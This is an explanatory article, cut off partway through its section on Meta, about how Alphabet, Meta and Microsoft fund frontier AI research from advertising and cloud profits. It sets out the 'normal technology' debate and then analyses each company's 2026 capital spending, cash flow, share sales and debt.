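# How Google, Meta and Microsoft fund AI research from advertising, software and cloud profits

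## What is the cross-subsidy, and why might it matter for the pace of AI?

Google, Meta and Microsoft develop frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. All three companies were already large and profitable when they began this work. Google and Meta made their money from advertising. Microsoft made its money from software and later also from cloud computing, which means renting out computers over the internet. Google has a cloud business too. A cross-subsidy is a company's use of profits from one activity to pay for another, such as using advertising profits to pay for an AI laboratory.

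OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no older business to draw on. Stand-alone labs like these can sell AI, through subscriptions and fees from companies that build on their models, or raise money from investors and lenders in return for a claim on what they may earn later. That money also depends on expected sales, because investors and lenders will stop providing it if they stop believing that a lab will ever sell much AI. Google's managers could, in principle, keep funding a lab through years in which hardly anybody bought its products.

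This difference could affect how fast AI advances. If a company can fund AI research only from what customers pay for AI, slow growth in those payments will slow the research. A company with another source of profit might escape that limit. Whether Google, Meta and Microsoft do depends on where their profits come from and who else has a claim to them.

### Stages and speed limits

The best-known case for expecting customers to adopt AI slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal". They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

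*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation is the development of products and applications that people can use. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use one of those products. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, often with changes to how firms work and to laws and norms. Uptake is a short word for this spread of AI into paid and regular use. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives an example from programming, in which a language model is the invention, a code editor built on it is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who use it to make simple apps.

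A different problem slows each stage. Researchers who invent methods tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the technique behind current AI. Product developers struggle to make a system do reliably what it can already do some of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unfinished cars on the road to learn. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

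How fast people adopt a technology depends on how fast they change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations are the slowest to change. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, and the gains came only when factory owners rebuilt their plants around the production line.

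Access to a model, then, is a poor measure of uptake. In their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan note that almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The percentages are now old, but a company that hopes to charge for a tool still needs to distinguish between people having it and using it for hours a week.

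In Part I of their essay, which deals with the speed of progress, Kapoor and Narayanan never argue that slow sales deprive research of funds. They do describe a loop between adoption and innovation, in which developers put a product into use, learn how it fails, improve it and put it into wider use. Narayanan says on one of his slides that adoption limits the speed of innovation because AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. The essay mentions cost only in passing, as something that might slow new methods. Their conclusion doesn't depend on sales funding research either. They hold that it stands "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI.

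The claim that revenue sets the pace of research is therefore an addition to the normal-technology account. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came close to making it in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation with Narayanan. Cotra worried about companies that use their AI mainly to speed up AI research, earn enough to keep going, and put just enough effort into products to keep investors interested enough to fund the next round. Such a company would need a minimum amount of revenue to carry on its research. Narayanan agreed that some executives had described this strategy, but he thought the companies had found the minimum much higher than they hoped. He also doubted that a lab could get far without deploying its AI, since he expects much of the learning to happen during deployment.

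Neither of them discussed advertising profits, but their exchange shows what a cross-subsidy could change. A lab inside a profitable company might have no minimum to reach, because it does not need to raise money from outside investors.

They also disagreed about what would follow. Cotra feared that the effects of AI would come late and all at once, after companies had spent a few years building up capability internally, and that governments would have little time to respond. Narayanan replied that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside the companies. His view therefore allows for rapid progress inside a company, and by November 2026 he and his colleagues were expecting something like it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while slow human and organisational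 change holds back the transformation of society.

They make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. The exception matters here because a company doesn't need customers to use its own models for its own research. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, citing papers written by frontier agents and rejected by expert reviewers.

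### The argument in four premises

The case that older profits let AI capability run ahead of the market has four premises:

1. Frontier research needs sums of money that grow fast.
2. Stand-alone labs can get those sums only by selling AI or by finding investors who will bet on future sales.
3. Google, Meta and Microsoft have profits that do not depend on the uptake of AI.
4. Their managers can spend those profits on research, and will.

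The models inside these three companies can therefore improve faster than people adopt them. Determining whether this has happened requires evidence about models and users as well as about money.

The history of the field makes it plausible that AI research needs fast-growing sums. Kapoor and Narayanan accept what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. They add that a shortage of suitable hardware, especially graphics chips, helped to hold neural networks back. But money alone may not be enough. In the same essay, they cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If good ideas are scarce, a company that doubles its research budget may get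 far less than twice the progress. The conclusion depends on money buying capability, which is not among the four premises.

A government or a rich donor could also fund a stand-alone lab. More importantly, investors who finance five years of research ahead of any profit free the lab from depending on today's customers, much as an advertising business does for a lab inside a large company. The remaining difference is that outside investors can refuse the next round, whereas a lab inside a large company depends on the decisions of its own managers. The gap between the two kinds of lab should therefore be narrow when investors are enthusiastic and widen when they lose confidence.

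The three companies' profits may be less independent of the AI boom than they seem, because a business that predates the boom can still come to depend on it. For example, a cloud division that rents chips to AI developers would earn less profit if those developers ran out of customers. Advertising might also depend on AI, if advertisements sell because of better models.

The last premise assumes that managers can fund AI research and intend to. They may have the cash but prefer to return it to shareholders, or they may find that paying customers want the same chips as the researchers. They may also lose the choice if lenders or shareholders object.

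Even if all four premises are true, the learning limit that Kapoor and Narayanan describe still applies, because advertising profits can pay for chips and salaries but not for twenty years of experience on the road. How much this matters depends on whether a lab can find a substitute for real-world practice, which Cotra and Narayanan identified in their conversation as something to watch. Cotra thought that training on games, code, simulations and a company's internal work might carry over to messier tasks. Narayanan said that a strong result of that kind would count against his thesis, and that the most convincing case would be a real-world skill developed mostly in a laboratory, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

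### Profit, cash and capital expenditure

Judging how much a company can spend on research requires distinguishing profit from cash. For example, an imaginary company called Harbour receives $100 billion from its advertising customers in one year and pays out $60 billion in wages, electricity and other running costs. The remaining $40 billion is its operating cash flow, the cash that a company's businesses bring in during a period before it buys any long-lived assets.

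Harbour then spends $50 billion on data centres, servers and chips. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or "capex". Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, so Harbour's is minus $10 billion. The company has to cover that $10 billion by drawing on its savings, borrowing or selling new shares.

In the same year Harbour reports a healthy profit. Accountants do not charge the whole price of a data centre against the year in which the company buys it. They spread the price over the asset's useful life, and the yearly charge is depreciation. If Harbour's equipment lasts five years, the charge for the first year is $10 billion, and the profit is $100 billion minus $60 billion minus $10 billion, or $30 billion. (The example ignores tax, interest and anything that Harbour bought earlier.)

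Suppose now that Harbour's revenue stays flat and that it buys another $50 billion of equipment every year. All figures are in billions of dollars:

| Year | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 50 | −10 |

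Free cash flow falls as soon as the spending starts, but profit takes five years to fall as far. Early in a building boom, profit therefore makes the spending look more affordable than it is. When spending stops, cash flow also recovers faster than profit. If Harbour bought nothing in its second year, its free cash flow would jump to $40 billion at once, but the cost of the first year's equipment would still reduce its profit by $10 billion a year until the end of year five.

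In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Meta had net income of $9.9 billion but free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

Free cash flow also matters to shareholders because companies ordinarily use it to pay dividends and buy back their own shares. Unless a company borrows, each extra dollar it spends on data centres leaves a dollar less to return to shareholders.

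### Research and customers in the same budget

Capital expenditure is the figure newspapers quote most often, but it is a poor measure of the cross-subsidy because it combines spending on different kinds of computing. Companies buy chips for research computing, which means running experiments and training new models, and for serving, also called inference, which means running finished models for users. They often buy chips for ordinary cloud computing too, and they report the combined total.

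Suppose Harbour has opened a cloud business and spends $35 billion of its $50 billion on equipment for cloud customers, many of whom have already signed contracts. Sales that a company has contracted but not yet delivered are its backlog, listed in its accounts as "remaining performance obligation". If those customers pay enough to cover the equipment and the cost of running it, the $35 billion is an ordinary investment rather than a subsidy.

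The other $15 billion buys chips for Harbour's AI lab, whose models bring in no revenue yet. The lab also spends $5 billion on researchers' wages, which are counted as running costs rather than capital expenditure. Harbour's cross-subsidy to research is therefore $20 billion in cash for the year. Counting the whole $50 billion as the subsidy would overstate it two and a half times and still leave out the wages.

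Large companies divide themselves into segments, parts whose revenue and profit they report separately. If Harbour made the lab its own segment, outsiders could see the lab's yearly loss. That loss would differ from the cash spent because it would include depreciation on the chips instead of their purchase price. If Harbour puts the lab's costs under advertising or head office, outsiders have to estimate them.

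The same caution applies to the whole industry. Its capital expenditure on technology infrastructure was $404 billion in 2025 and should reach $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to figures from Melissa Otto of S&P Global that Gerut reports. These sums are not research budgets, so the near-doubling forecast for 2026 does not mean that research spending will double.

An investment can also become a subsidy after the money has been spent. If half of Harbour's expected cloud customers fail to appear, its advertising profits have to cover the cost of the idle equipment. This unplanned subsidy would help research only if the managers gave the spare chips to the lab.

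## How has Google paid for its AI research?

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that had no products for sale, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Co-founder Demis Hassabis, who still runs DeepMind, sold because he knew that the AI race would go to whoever could afford to stay in it, according to a Sebastian Mallaby biography described in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. In 2015 Google's founders put Google, DeepMind and several smaller ventures under a new holding company, Alphabet, whose accounts now cover all of them.

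### A laboratory without customers

DeepMind is a British company and has to publish its own accounts, so outsiders could follow its finances more closely than those of most corporate laboratories. It lost £470 million on revenue of £103 million in 2018, and £477 million on revenue of £266 million in 2019. Even the revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which paid DeepMind for research.

Alphabet covered DeepMind's losses with loans from another company in the group. In 2019 that company waived £1.1 billion of the debt, which DeepMind could have repaid only from later earnings. The waiver didn't make Alphabet as a whole any poorer, because the lender's loss and DeepMind's gain cancelled out.

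The next year DeepMind reported a profit of £44 million on revenue of £826 million. The profit came from other Alphabet companies paying it about three times as much for its work, not from new outside customers. These fees were not market prices. Alphabet could have set them lower, let DeepMind report another loss and lent it the difference, and the researchers would have had the same money to spend. DeepMind's losses up to 2019 are therefore better evidence that Alphabet subsidized it than its later profits are that the subsidy ended.

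According to Axios, Google's cash lets DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research without worrying much about revenue. Hassabis says they still have that freedom. At Davos he was asked whether he felt pushed to earn money from AI through advertisements, as OpenAI, which projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, was starting to do. "We don't feel any immediate pressure to make ... knee-jerk decisions," he told Axios. His answer concerned a single product decision and is little evidence of how large his budget is or who sets it.

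Hassabis had also once tried to take DeepMind out of Google. He and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards the separation, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Google refused. At DeepMind's 2019 rate of loss, the $1 billion would have lasted less than two years, after which an independent DeepMind would have needed either sales or another large backer. With Google's funding, DeepMind did not have to find either, but Google's managers remained in charge.

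### LaMDA, and the merger of 2023

The clearest case of Google's research running ahead of its products came from outside DeepMind. Google had a second AI group, Google Brain, and Google researchers in California worked on chatbots for years before the public had heard of ChatGPT. In January 2020 they described Meena, a chatbot designed to converse on any subject. Its successor, LaMDA, had up to 137 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Google showed LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021, but nobody outside the company could use it until August 2022, when Google began letting small groups try it in a restricted demonstration app.

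OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google opened access to its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, 22 months after demonstrating LaMDA. Bard initially ran on a version of that model.

Advertising paid for LaMDA and let Google delay its release for longer than a laboratory that depended on its own sales could hardly have afforded. Google's executives told staff in December 2022 that wrong answers would do more harm to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot could reduce its advertising income. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war*, written about Google's 2026 products, points out that people who get an answer directly may be less likely to click on an advertisement. The same would have been true of a chatbot in 2021.

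LaMDA is weaker evidence for the wider argument than it looks. In Kapoor and Narayanan's terms, the delay fell between invention and product, before customers could be slow to adopt it. The case shows that a rich company can hold a capable model for nearly two years without any sales, but not that the public would have ignored the model, and the rush to ChatGPT suggests the opposite. Google also lost its long head start. Two of LaMDA's main developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, and OpenAI, which had to keep finding investors, was the first to reach a mass audience with a chatbot.

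Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain in April 2023, under Hassabis. He has since attributed the merger partly to a shortage of chips, saying in an interview that Google "didn't have enough compute to have two, you know, frontier projects" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Alphabet was among the most profitable companies in the world in 2023, but it could not, or would not, supply two teams with enough computing power to train frontier models.

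The merger also brought research closer to products. Hassabis described the new Google DeepMind to *Fortune* as the company's "engine room", connected to Search, YouTube and Chrome. He also spoke of recovering the "shipping culture" that Google had 10 to 15 years earlier. In May 2026 he told Axios that Google's researchers build technologies "that get immediately deployed into multibillion-dollar products".

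Some of Google DeepMind's work is therefore development for the old businesses. Google's Chrome, advertising and search teams began using its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026 to write their own software. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that month that the teams had delivered 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. If a better model brings in more searches or makes engineers more productive, the search business benefits from some of the research it funds. Alphabet's accounts don't show how much of the research budget is a subsidy in the strict sense, meaning money that search spends and never gets back, but they do allow a rough estimate of the budget's size.

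### Where the research appears in Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet reports three segments. Google Services covers search, YouTube, the Android and Chrome software, subscriptions and devices. Google Cloud rents out computing and sells office software and AI chips. Other Bets contains younger ventures, mainly self-driving taxis and internet access. DeepMind was part of Other Bets until January 2023, when Alphabet moved it to a fourth line, now called "Alphabet-level activities", which is not a segment and has no revenue of its own.

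In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet had revenue of $127.6 billion and operating income of $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Operating income is revenue minus running costs and depreciation, before interest, tax and any gains or losses on investments. Google Services earned operating income of $39.2 billion and Google Cloud $11.1 billion, a total of $50.3 billion. Alphabet's operating income was $9.7 billion below that total because Other Bets lost $2.0 billion and Alphabet-level activities cost $7.7 billion, according to 东方财富网's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026), a report on the results from a Chinese financial website.

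Operating income by line, in billions of dollars:

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 33.5 | 39.5 | 39.2 |
| Google Cloud | 3.6 | 8.8 | 11.1 |
| Other Bets | −1.4 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Alphabet-level activities | −4.5 | −5.8 | −7.7 |
| Total | 31.2 | 40.8 | 40.6 |

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for the three months to June, says the fourth line "primarily" reflects shared AI research and development, including the pay of the people who develop Alphabet's general AI models and the cost of the computing they use. The line also includes philanthropy, some finance, personnel and legal costs, some fines, severance pay, and gains or losses from hedging against currency movements.

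So $7.7 billion is a fair first estimate of what Alphabet spent on developing its frontier models in the third quarter. It is too high because it includes other head-office costs, and too low because it leaves out AI work charged to a single business, such as the driving software for Alphabet's taxis. The head-office costs may include a $1.0 billion charge that Alphabet took in the third quarter for two European fines, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). If so, a good part of the rise from $5.8 billion in the second quarter has nothing to do with AI. Any sensible figure for AI research is well below Alphabet's entire research and development expense, which was $18.2 billion in the second quarter and includes ordinary product engineering.

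Spending on this line rose 71% in a year when revenue rose 25%, taking it from 4.4% of revenue to 6%. Google Services still earned five times as much as the line cost, so on this measure it can easily fund the research.

Google Cloud could now pay for the research too. In the third quarter of 2025, its operating income was less than the cost of the Alphabet-level line alone. In the second quarter of 2026, it exceeded that cost and the Other Bets loss combined, and in the third quarter it did so again, by $1.4 billion. However, Google Cloud sells access to the Gemini models without bearing the cost of developing them, which Alphabet charges to the Alphabet-level line. If Google Cloud paid a share, its 36% profit margin would be lower. The same is true of Google Services, which uses the models in search. Moving costs between lines would not change Alphabet's total operating income, which is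 over $40 billion a quarter after paying for the research.

The more serious weakness of the $7.7 billion figure is that it includes depreciation on the researchers' computers instead of their purchase price. Alphabet's depreciation in the third quarter was $8.4 billion, and its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion. Alphabet does not publish model development's share of either, but if it were a fifth of both, a figure chosen only for illustration, the fourth line would include $1.7 billion of depreciation, while Alphabet paid $10.3 billion for the researchers' new equipment. Counting the purchases instead of the depreciation would raise the quarter's cash cost of research to about $16 billion. Google Services' profit would still cover that, but would leave much less for everything else.

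### The cash runs short

Alphabet's capital expenditure has risen in every quarter since the summer of 2025, from $24.0 billion to $27.9 billion, $35.7 billion, $44.9 billion and then $51.4 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 121% of operating cash flow, and free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion the quarter before.

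Equipment is only part of the explanation. Operating cash flow also fell by 13%, even though operating income rose by 30%. The cause was working capital, which is money tied up by the timing of sales and payments. It includes goods made but not yet sold, bills that customers have not yet paid, and the company's own bills and taxes. For example, a company that delivers a system in September and is paid in November records the profit in September but doesn't have the cash until November.

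In billions of dollars:

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations before working capital | 44.6 | 59.7 | +15.1 |
| Working capital | +3.8 | −17.4 | −21.2 |
| Operating cash flow | 48.4 | 42.3 | −6.1 |
| Capital expenditure | 24.0 | 51.4 | +27.4 |
| Free cash flow | 24.5 | −9.1 | −33.5 |

Without the $17.4 billion that went into working capital, free cash flow would have been about $8.4 billion. That figure is generous to Alphabet, because some of the drain will recur. Customers owed it $3.9 billion more at the end of the quarter than at the start, and it put $3.2 billion into inventory. Rijo notes that Alphabet gives no reason for the inventory build-up, but it has begun to sell complete systems of its own AI chips, which it must make before delivering them. Growing hardware sales tend to tie up more cash each year.

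In July Alphabet made a one-time payment of $5.2 billion to settle a 2018 European fine over its Android software. It had already deducted the fine from profit in earlier years, so the payment reduced the quarter's cash but not its earnings. Excluding only this payment, free cash flow was about minus $3.9 billion. Underlying free cash flow in the third quarter was therefore probably between a small shortfall and a modest surplus.

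Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's businesses generated $127.1 billion in cash, enough to cover 96% of the $132.0 billion it spent on long-lived assets. Over the twelve months to September, free cash flow fell by 73% but was still positive, at $19.7 billion.

Alphabet still plans to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026, which leaves between $63 billion and $73 billion for the fourth quarter. In the third quarter, its operations produced $59.7 billion before changes in working capital. The same amount in the fourth quarter would not cover even the lower figure, even if Alphabet paid no fine, added no inventory and collected every customer payment on time. Alphabet has promised a significant further increase in spending for 2027, according to 东方财富网.

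Alphabet reported net income of $174.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than twice its operating income. The difference came from its investments, which include holdings in private companies and a large stake in SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI. Alphabet recorded $135.9 billion of gains on its shareholdings in those six months, mostly on shares it still owned. Gains on unsold shares provide no cash for research until Alphabet sells them. In the third quarter, Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on the same portfolio, and its net income fell by 24% even though its businesses were earning more.

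### New shares, new debt and no buybacks

Alphabet raised $49.6 billion by selling shares in the first week of June 2026. As recently as May, Axios had written that Google's existing business let it invest more than $180 billion a year without having to raise money constantly like its rivals.

Press reports put the sale at $84.8 billion, the figure that Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, gives. The smaller number is the one that reached Alphabet's bank account that month. Alphabet breaks it down as follows:

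- $20.5 billion from ordinary shares sold to the public, half of them Class A shares, which carry a vote, and half Class C shares, which don't.
- $10.0 billion from ordinary shares sold privately to Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built.
- $19.0 billion from preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend of 6.25% a year and later convert into ordinary shares.

Alphabet also arranged to sell up to $40 billion of further shares gradually on the stock market, but had sold none of them by the end of June. The headline figure of $84.8 billion must include most of that programme, because the completed sales total only $49.6 billion. Adding the full programme to those sales gives $89.6 billion, which does not exactly match the headline figure.

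Alphabet said it would use the June proceeds for general purposes, including capital expenditure on AI computing, but it intends the $40 billion programme mainly for tax on its employees' shares. Alphabet pays its staff partly in stock, and when the shares become theirs, it keeps some and pays the tax in cash. Payments connected with staff shares came to $12.1 billion in the first half of 2026. If new investors cover that bill, Alphabet can spend the same amount of operating cash on data centres, so the difference in purpose matters less than it appears to. In the third quarter Alphabet sold another $12.4 billion of stock, probably through this programme.

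Alphabet also borrowed. Its long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion in June 2026 and $125.1 billion in September, after it issued $28.7 billion of notes (bonds, or loans that investors can trade) in the third quarter. It borrowed in dollars, sterling, euros, yen, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars, and one of its notes falls due in 2126. Interest cost it $1.3 billion in the second quarter, five times as much as a year earlier and about 3% of operating income. Debt on this scale doesn't threaten the company, but it gives lenders a new claim on search profits.

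Alphabet also stopped buying back its own shares. It spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 but nothing in the first nine months of 2026, although its board had authorised another $69.5 billion. It kept paying dividends and raised them by 5%, but these came to only $5.2 billion for the half-year. Stopping buybacks was Alphabet's cheapest source of new money, and it covered about two thirds of the $41 billion increase in capital expenditure between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

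Where did the new money go? The cash flow statement for the first half of 2026, in billions of dollars, gives a fuller answer than the free cash flow figure can:

| Cash in | | Cash out | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 84.9 | Capital expenditure | 80.6 |
| New debt, minus repayments | 51.0 | Buying companies and intangible assets | 33.7 |
| New shares | 49.6 | Stakes in private companies, net | 20.4 |
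| Sale of stakes in subsidiaries | 3.8 | Staff share payments | 12.1 |
| | | Traded securities, net | 9.8 |
| | | Dividends | 5.2 |
| | | Other | 2.2 |
| | | Added to cash | 25.2 |
| **Total** | **189.2** | **Total** | **189.2** |

In those six months Alphabet's businesses still paid for all of its data centres and chips, with $4.3 billion left over. That was not enough to also cover the purchases of Wiz, a security company, for $29.5 billion and Intersect for $5.9 billion, the stakes in private companies, and a larger reserve. In the third quarter Alphabet again raised far more than it needed, $41.1 billion against a shortfall of $9.1 billion.

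Alphabet's operating cash flow still covered 82% of its capital expenditure in the third quarter. Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quotes, therefore went too far when he concluded in October that Alphabet was now paying for the AI build-out with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. The timing of the share sale matters more than its size. Alphabet sold stock before it had run out of money, which suggests that its managers did not expect the businesses to cover their plans for late 2026 and 2027.

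Alphabet can fall back on its cash and traded securities, which came to $265.1 billion at the end of September. In June, however, $80.0 billion of the $242.5 billion total was SpaceX stock that Alphabet could not yet freely sell. The remaining $162.5 billion was still a large reserve.

### What search can still pay for

Alphabet does not report its search engine's profit separately. In the third quarter, search brought in $63.4 billion of Google Services' $96.3 billion in revenue. Advertising of all kinds, including search, made up 85% of the segment's revenue, so the segment's profit is a reasonable stand-in for the profit of the old advertising business.

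If Google Cloud had earned nothing, Google Services would have been about $10 billion short of covering the quarter's capital expenditure, even on a generous estimate. Its $39.2 billion profit would have fallen to $29.5 billion after covering Alphabet-level costs and the Other Bets loss. Tax at the 19% rate Alphabet reported for the first half of the year would reduce that to about $24 billion. Adding back depreciation and pay in shares, which are non-cash costs, for all of Alphabet, including cloud, brings the total to roughly $41 billion. A year earlier, Google Services could have paid for the quarter's entire capital expenditure of $24.0 billion.

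Much of the equipment is for customers who have already signed contracts. Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion in September, and in June nearly all of it came from Google Cloud. If those customers pay as promised, their payments will eventually cover the equipment that search revenue is funding now.

Alphabet's own purchase commitments are larger. In September they totalled $924.4 billion, up from $811.0 billion three months earlier, according to Rijo, and covered chips, servers, energy and video rights, among other things. The September total is more than five times Alphabet's operating cash flow over the past year. This comparison is rough because the payments stretch past 2031 and some are for running costs that operating cash flow already deducts. Alphabet also has a further $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started, mostly for data centres and energy.

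Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If a data centre's tenant fails to pay, Alphabet must cover the payments, but the guarantees it described in June allow it to take over the lease and use the building itself. A slump among AI companies could therefore leave Google's researchers with spare computing power, paid for by its search business.

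On the figures for 2026, Google's search business can pay for the research, even at the higher cash estimate of $16 billion a quarter and even if the cloud made no profit. The build-out costs more than search can cover. It now takes the cloud's earnings as well and, from the last quarter of 2026, very probably outside money. In funding the build-out, Alphabet now resembles the stand-alone labs, because it also needs investors who believe that the customers will come.

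## How does Meta pay for its frontier lab?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has no second business like Google's cloud division, which now earns enough to help pay for Google's research. Riley (2026), in *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*, reports that advertisers supplied $63.1 billion, or 98%, of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Meta is therefore the purest case of the cross-subsidy, since nearly all the money for its AI lab comes from advertising or from lenders who expect to be repaid out of future advertising revenue.

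### From free models to a frontier lab

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, set up a research group called FAIR in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. FAIR published its findings and gave away much of its software. From 2023 Meta also released Llama, a family of language models that almost anyone could download and use for free. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, wrote in a public letter in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not hurt its revenue as it would for a lab that depended on such sales.

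Developers were unenthusiastic about Llama 4 in April 2025, and Zuckerberg largely restarted Meta's AI effort. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as chief AI officer to lead a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which began hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals.

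The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. By the summer, Meta was offering version 1.1 to outside developers and reported that its free assistant had 60% more daily users than before it switched to Muse Spark (Meta, 2026). In early September it launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop for its users and handle their email and calendars. Muse Wonder, which Meta calls its first frontier model, followed in October.

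Zuckerberg had committed most of the money before he knew whether any of this would work. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), the transcript of a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, he recalled that Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025. "We haven't seen the models yet," he said of that moment, and he remembered asking Wang whether he was sure.

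The story is probably a little polished, but it fits the sequence of events. Meta spent most of a year hiring and building before the lab released a model, and longer before it had a product to charge for. A stand-alone lab would first have had to persuade investors to fund that work, while Zuckerberg only needed advertisers to keep buying space on Facebook and Instagram, and an unfinished language model gave them no reason to stop.

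### People and machines

Meta's hiring campaign drew attention for its pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was trying to keep those people, and Meta disputed that such offers were common. But that October, Meta told investors that paying staff, "particularly AI talent", would be the second-largest cause of its cost growth in 2026, after infrastructure, according to The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

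Even on Altman's figures, the researchers cost much less than their computers. Fifty bonuses of $100 million would total $5 billion, which Meta spent on capital expenditure about every 13 days in the third quarter of 2026. The whole Scale AI investment equals less than six weeks of spending at that rate.

Capital expenditure also leaves out some of Meta's computing costs. Meta rents capacity from other companies' clouds, and it listed that rent among the infrastructure costs that would account for most of its expense growth in 2026. Rent is a running cost, so it reduces operating cash flow. In October, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, added the cost of AI tokens from outside suppliers, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call with analysts. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. Some of Meta's advertising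 revenue therefore goes to other AI companies.

Meta's accounts don't show the lab's total cost. Alphabet's have a separate line that consists largely of model development, but Meta reports only two segments, Family of Apps, which covers its social networks and messaging services, and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. In the third quarter, Family of Apps had operating income of $17.1 billion and Reality Labs lost $4.1 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. The difference equals Meta's total operating income of $13.0 billion, so the lab's costs must be included in one or both segments.

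The company's total costs give a rough idea of the strain. They rose 68% over the year to $51.6 billion, but that includes a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement. Without the charge, costs rose by $11.0 billion, or 36%, while revenue rose by $13.4 billion, or 26%. Higher costs therefore absorbed more than four fifths of the additional revenue. Operating income before the charge still grew, by 11%, to $22.9 billion. (Meta's net income more than tripled, but only because a tax charge of $15.9 billion had depressed the figure for the year before.)

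Meta originally forecast total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion for 2026, but by October it had raised the forecast to between $175 billion and $179 billion. The settlement accounts for nearly all of the increase, so the running cost of the AI programme has stayed close to plan. Capital expenditure has risen above plan, and analysts' average forecast of it for 2026 rose by more than $14 billion between April and October, to about $140 billion, according to Gerut.

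### Where the cash went

Meta's cash flow in the third quarter, beside the previous quarter and the year before, in billions of dollars:

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Operating cash flow | 30.0 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

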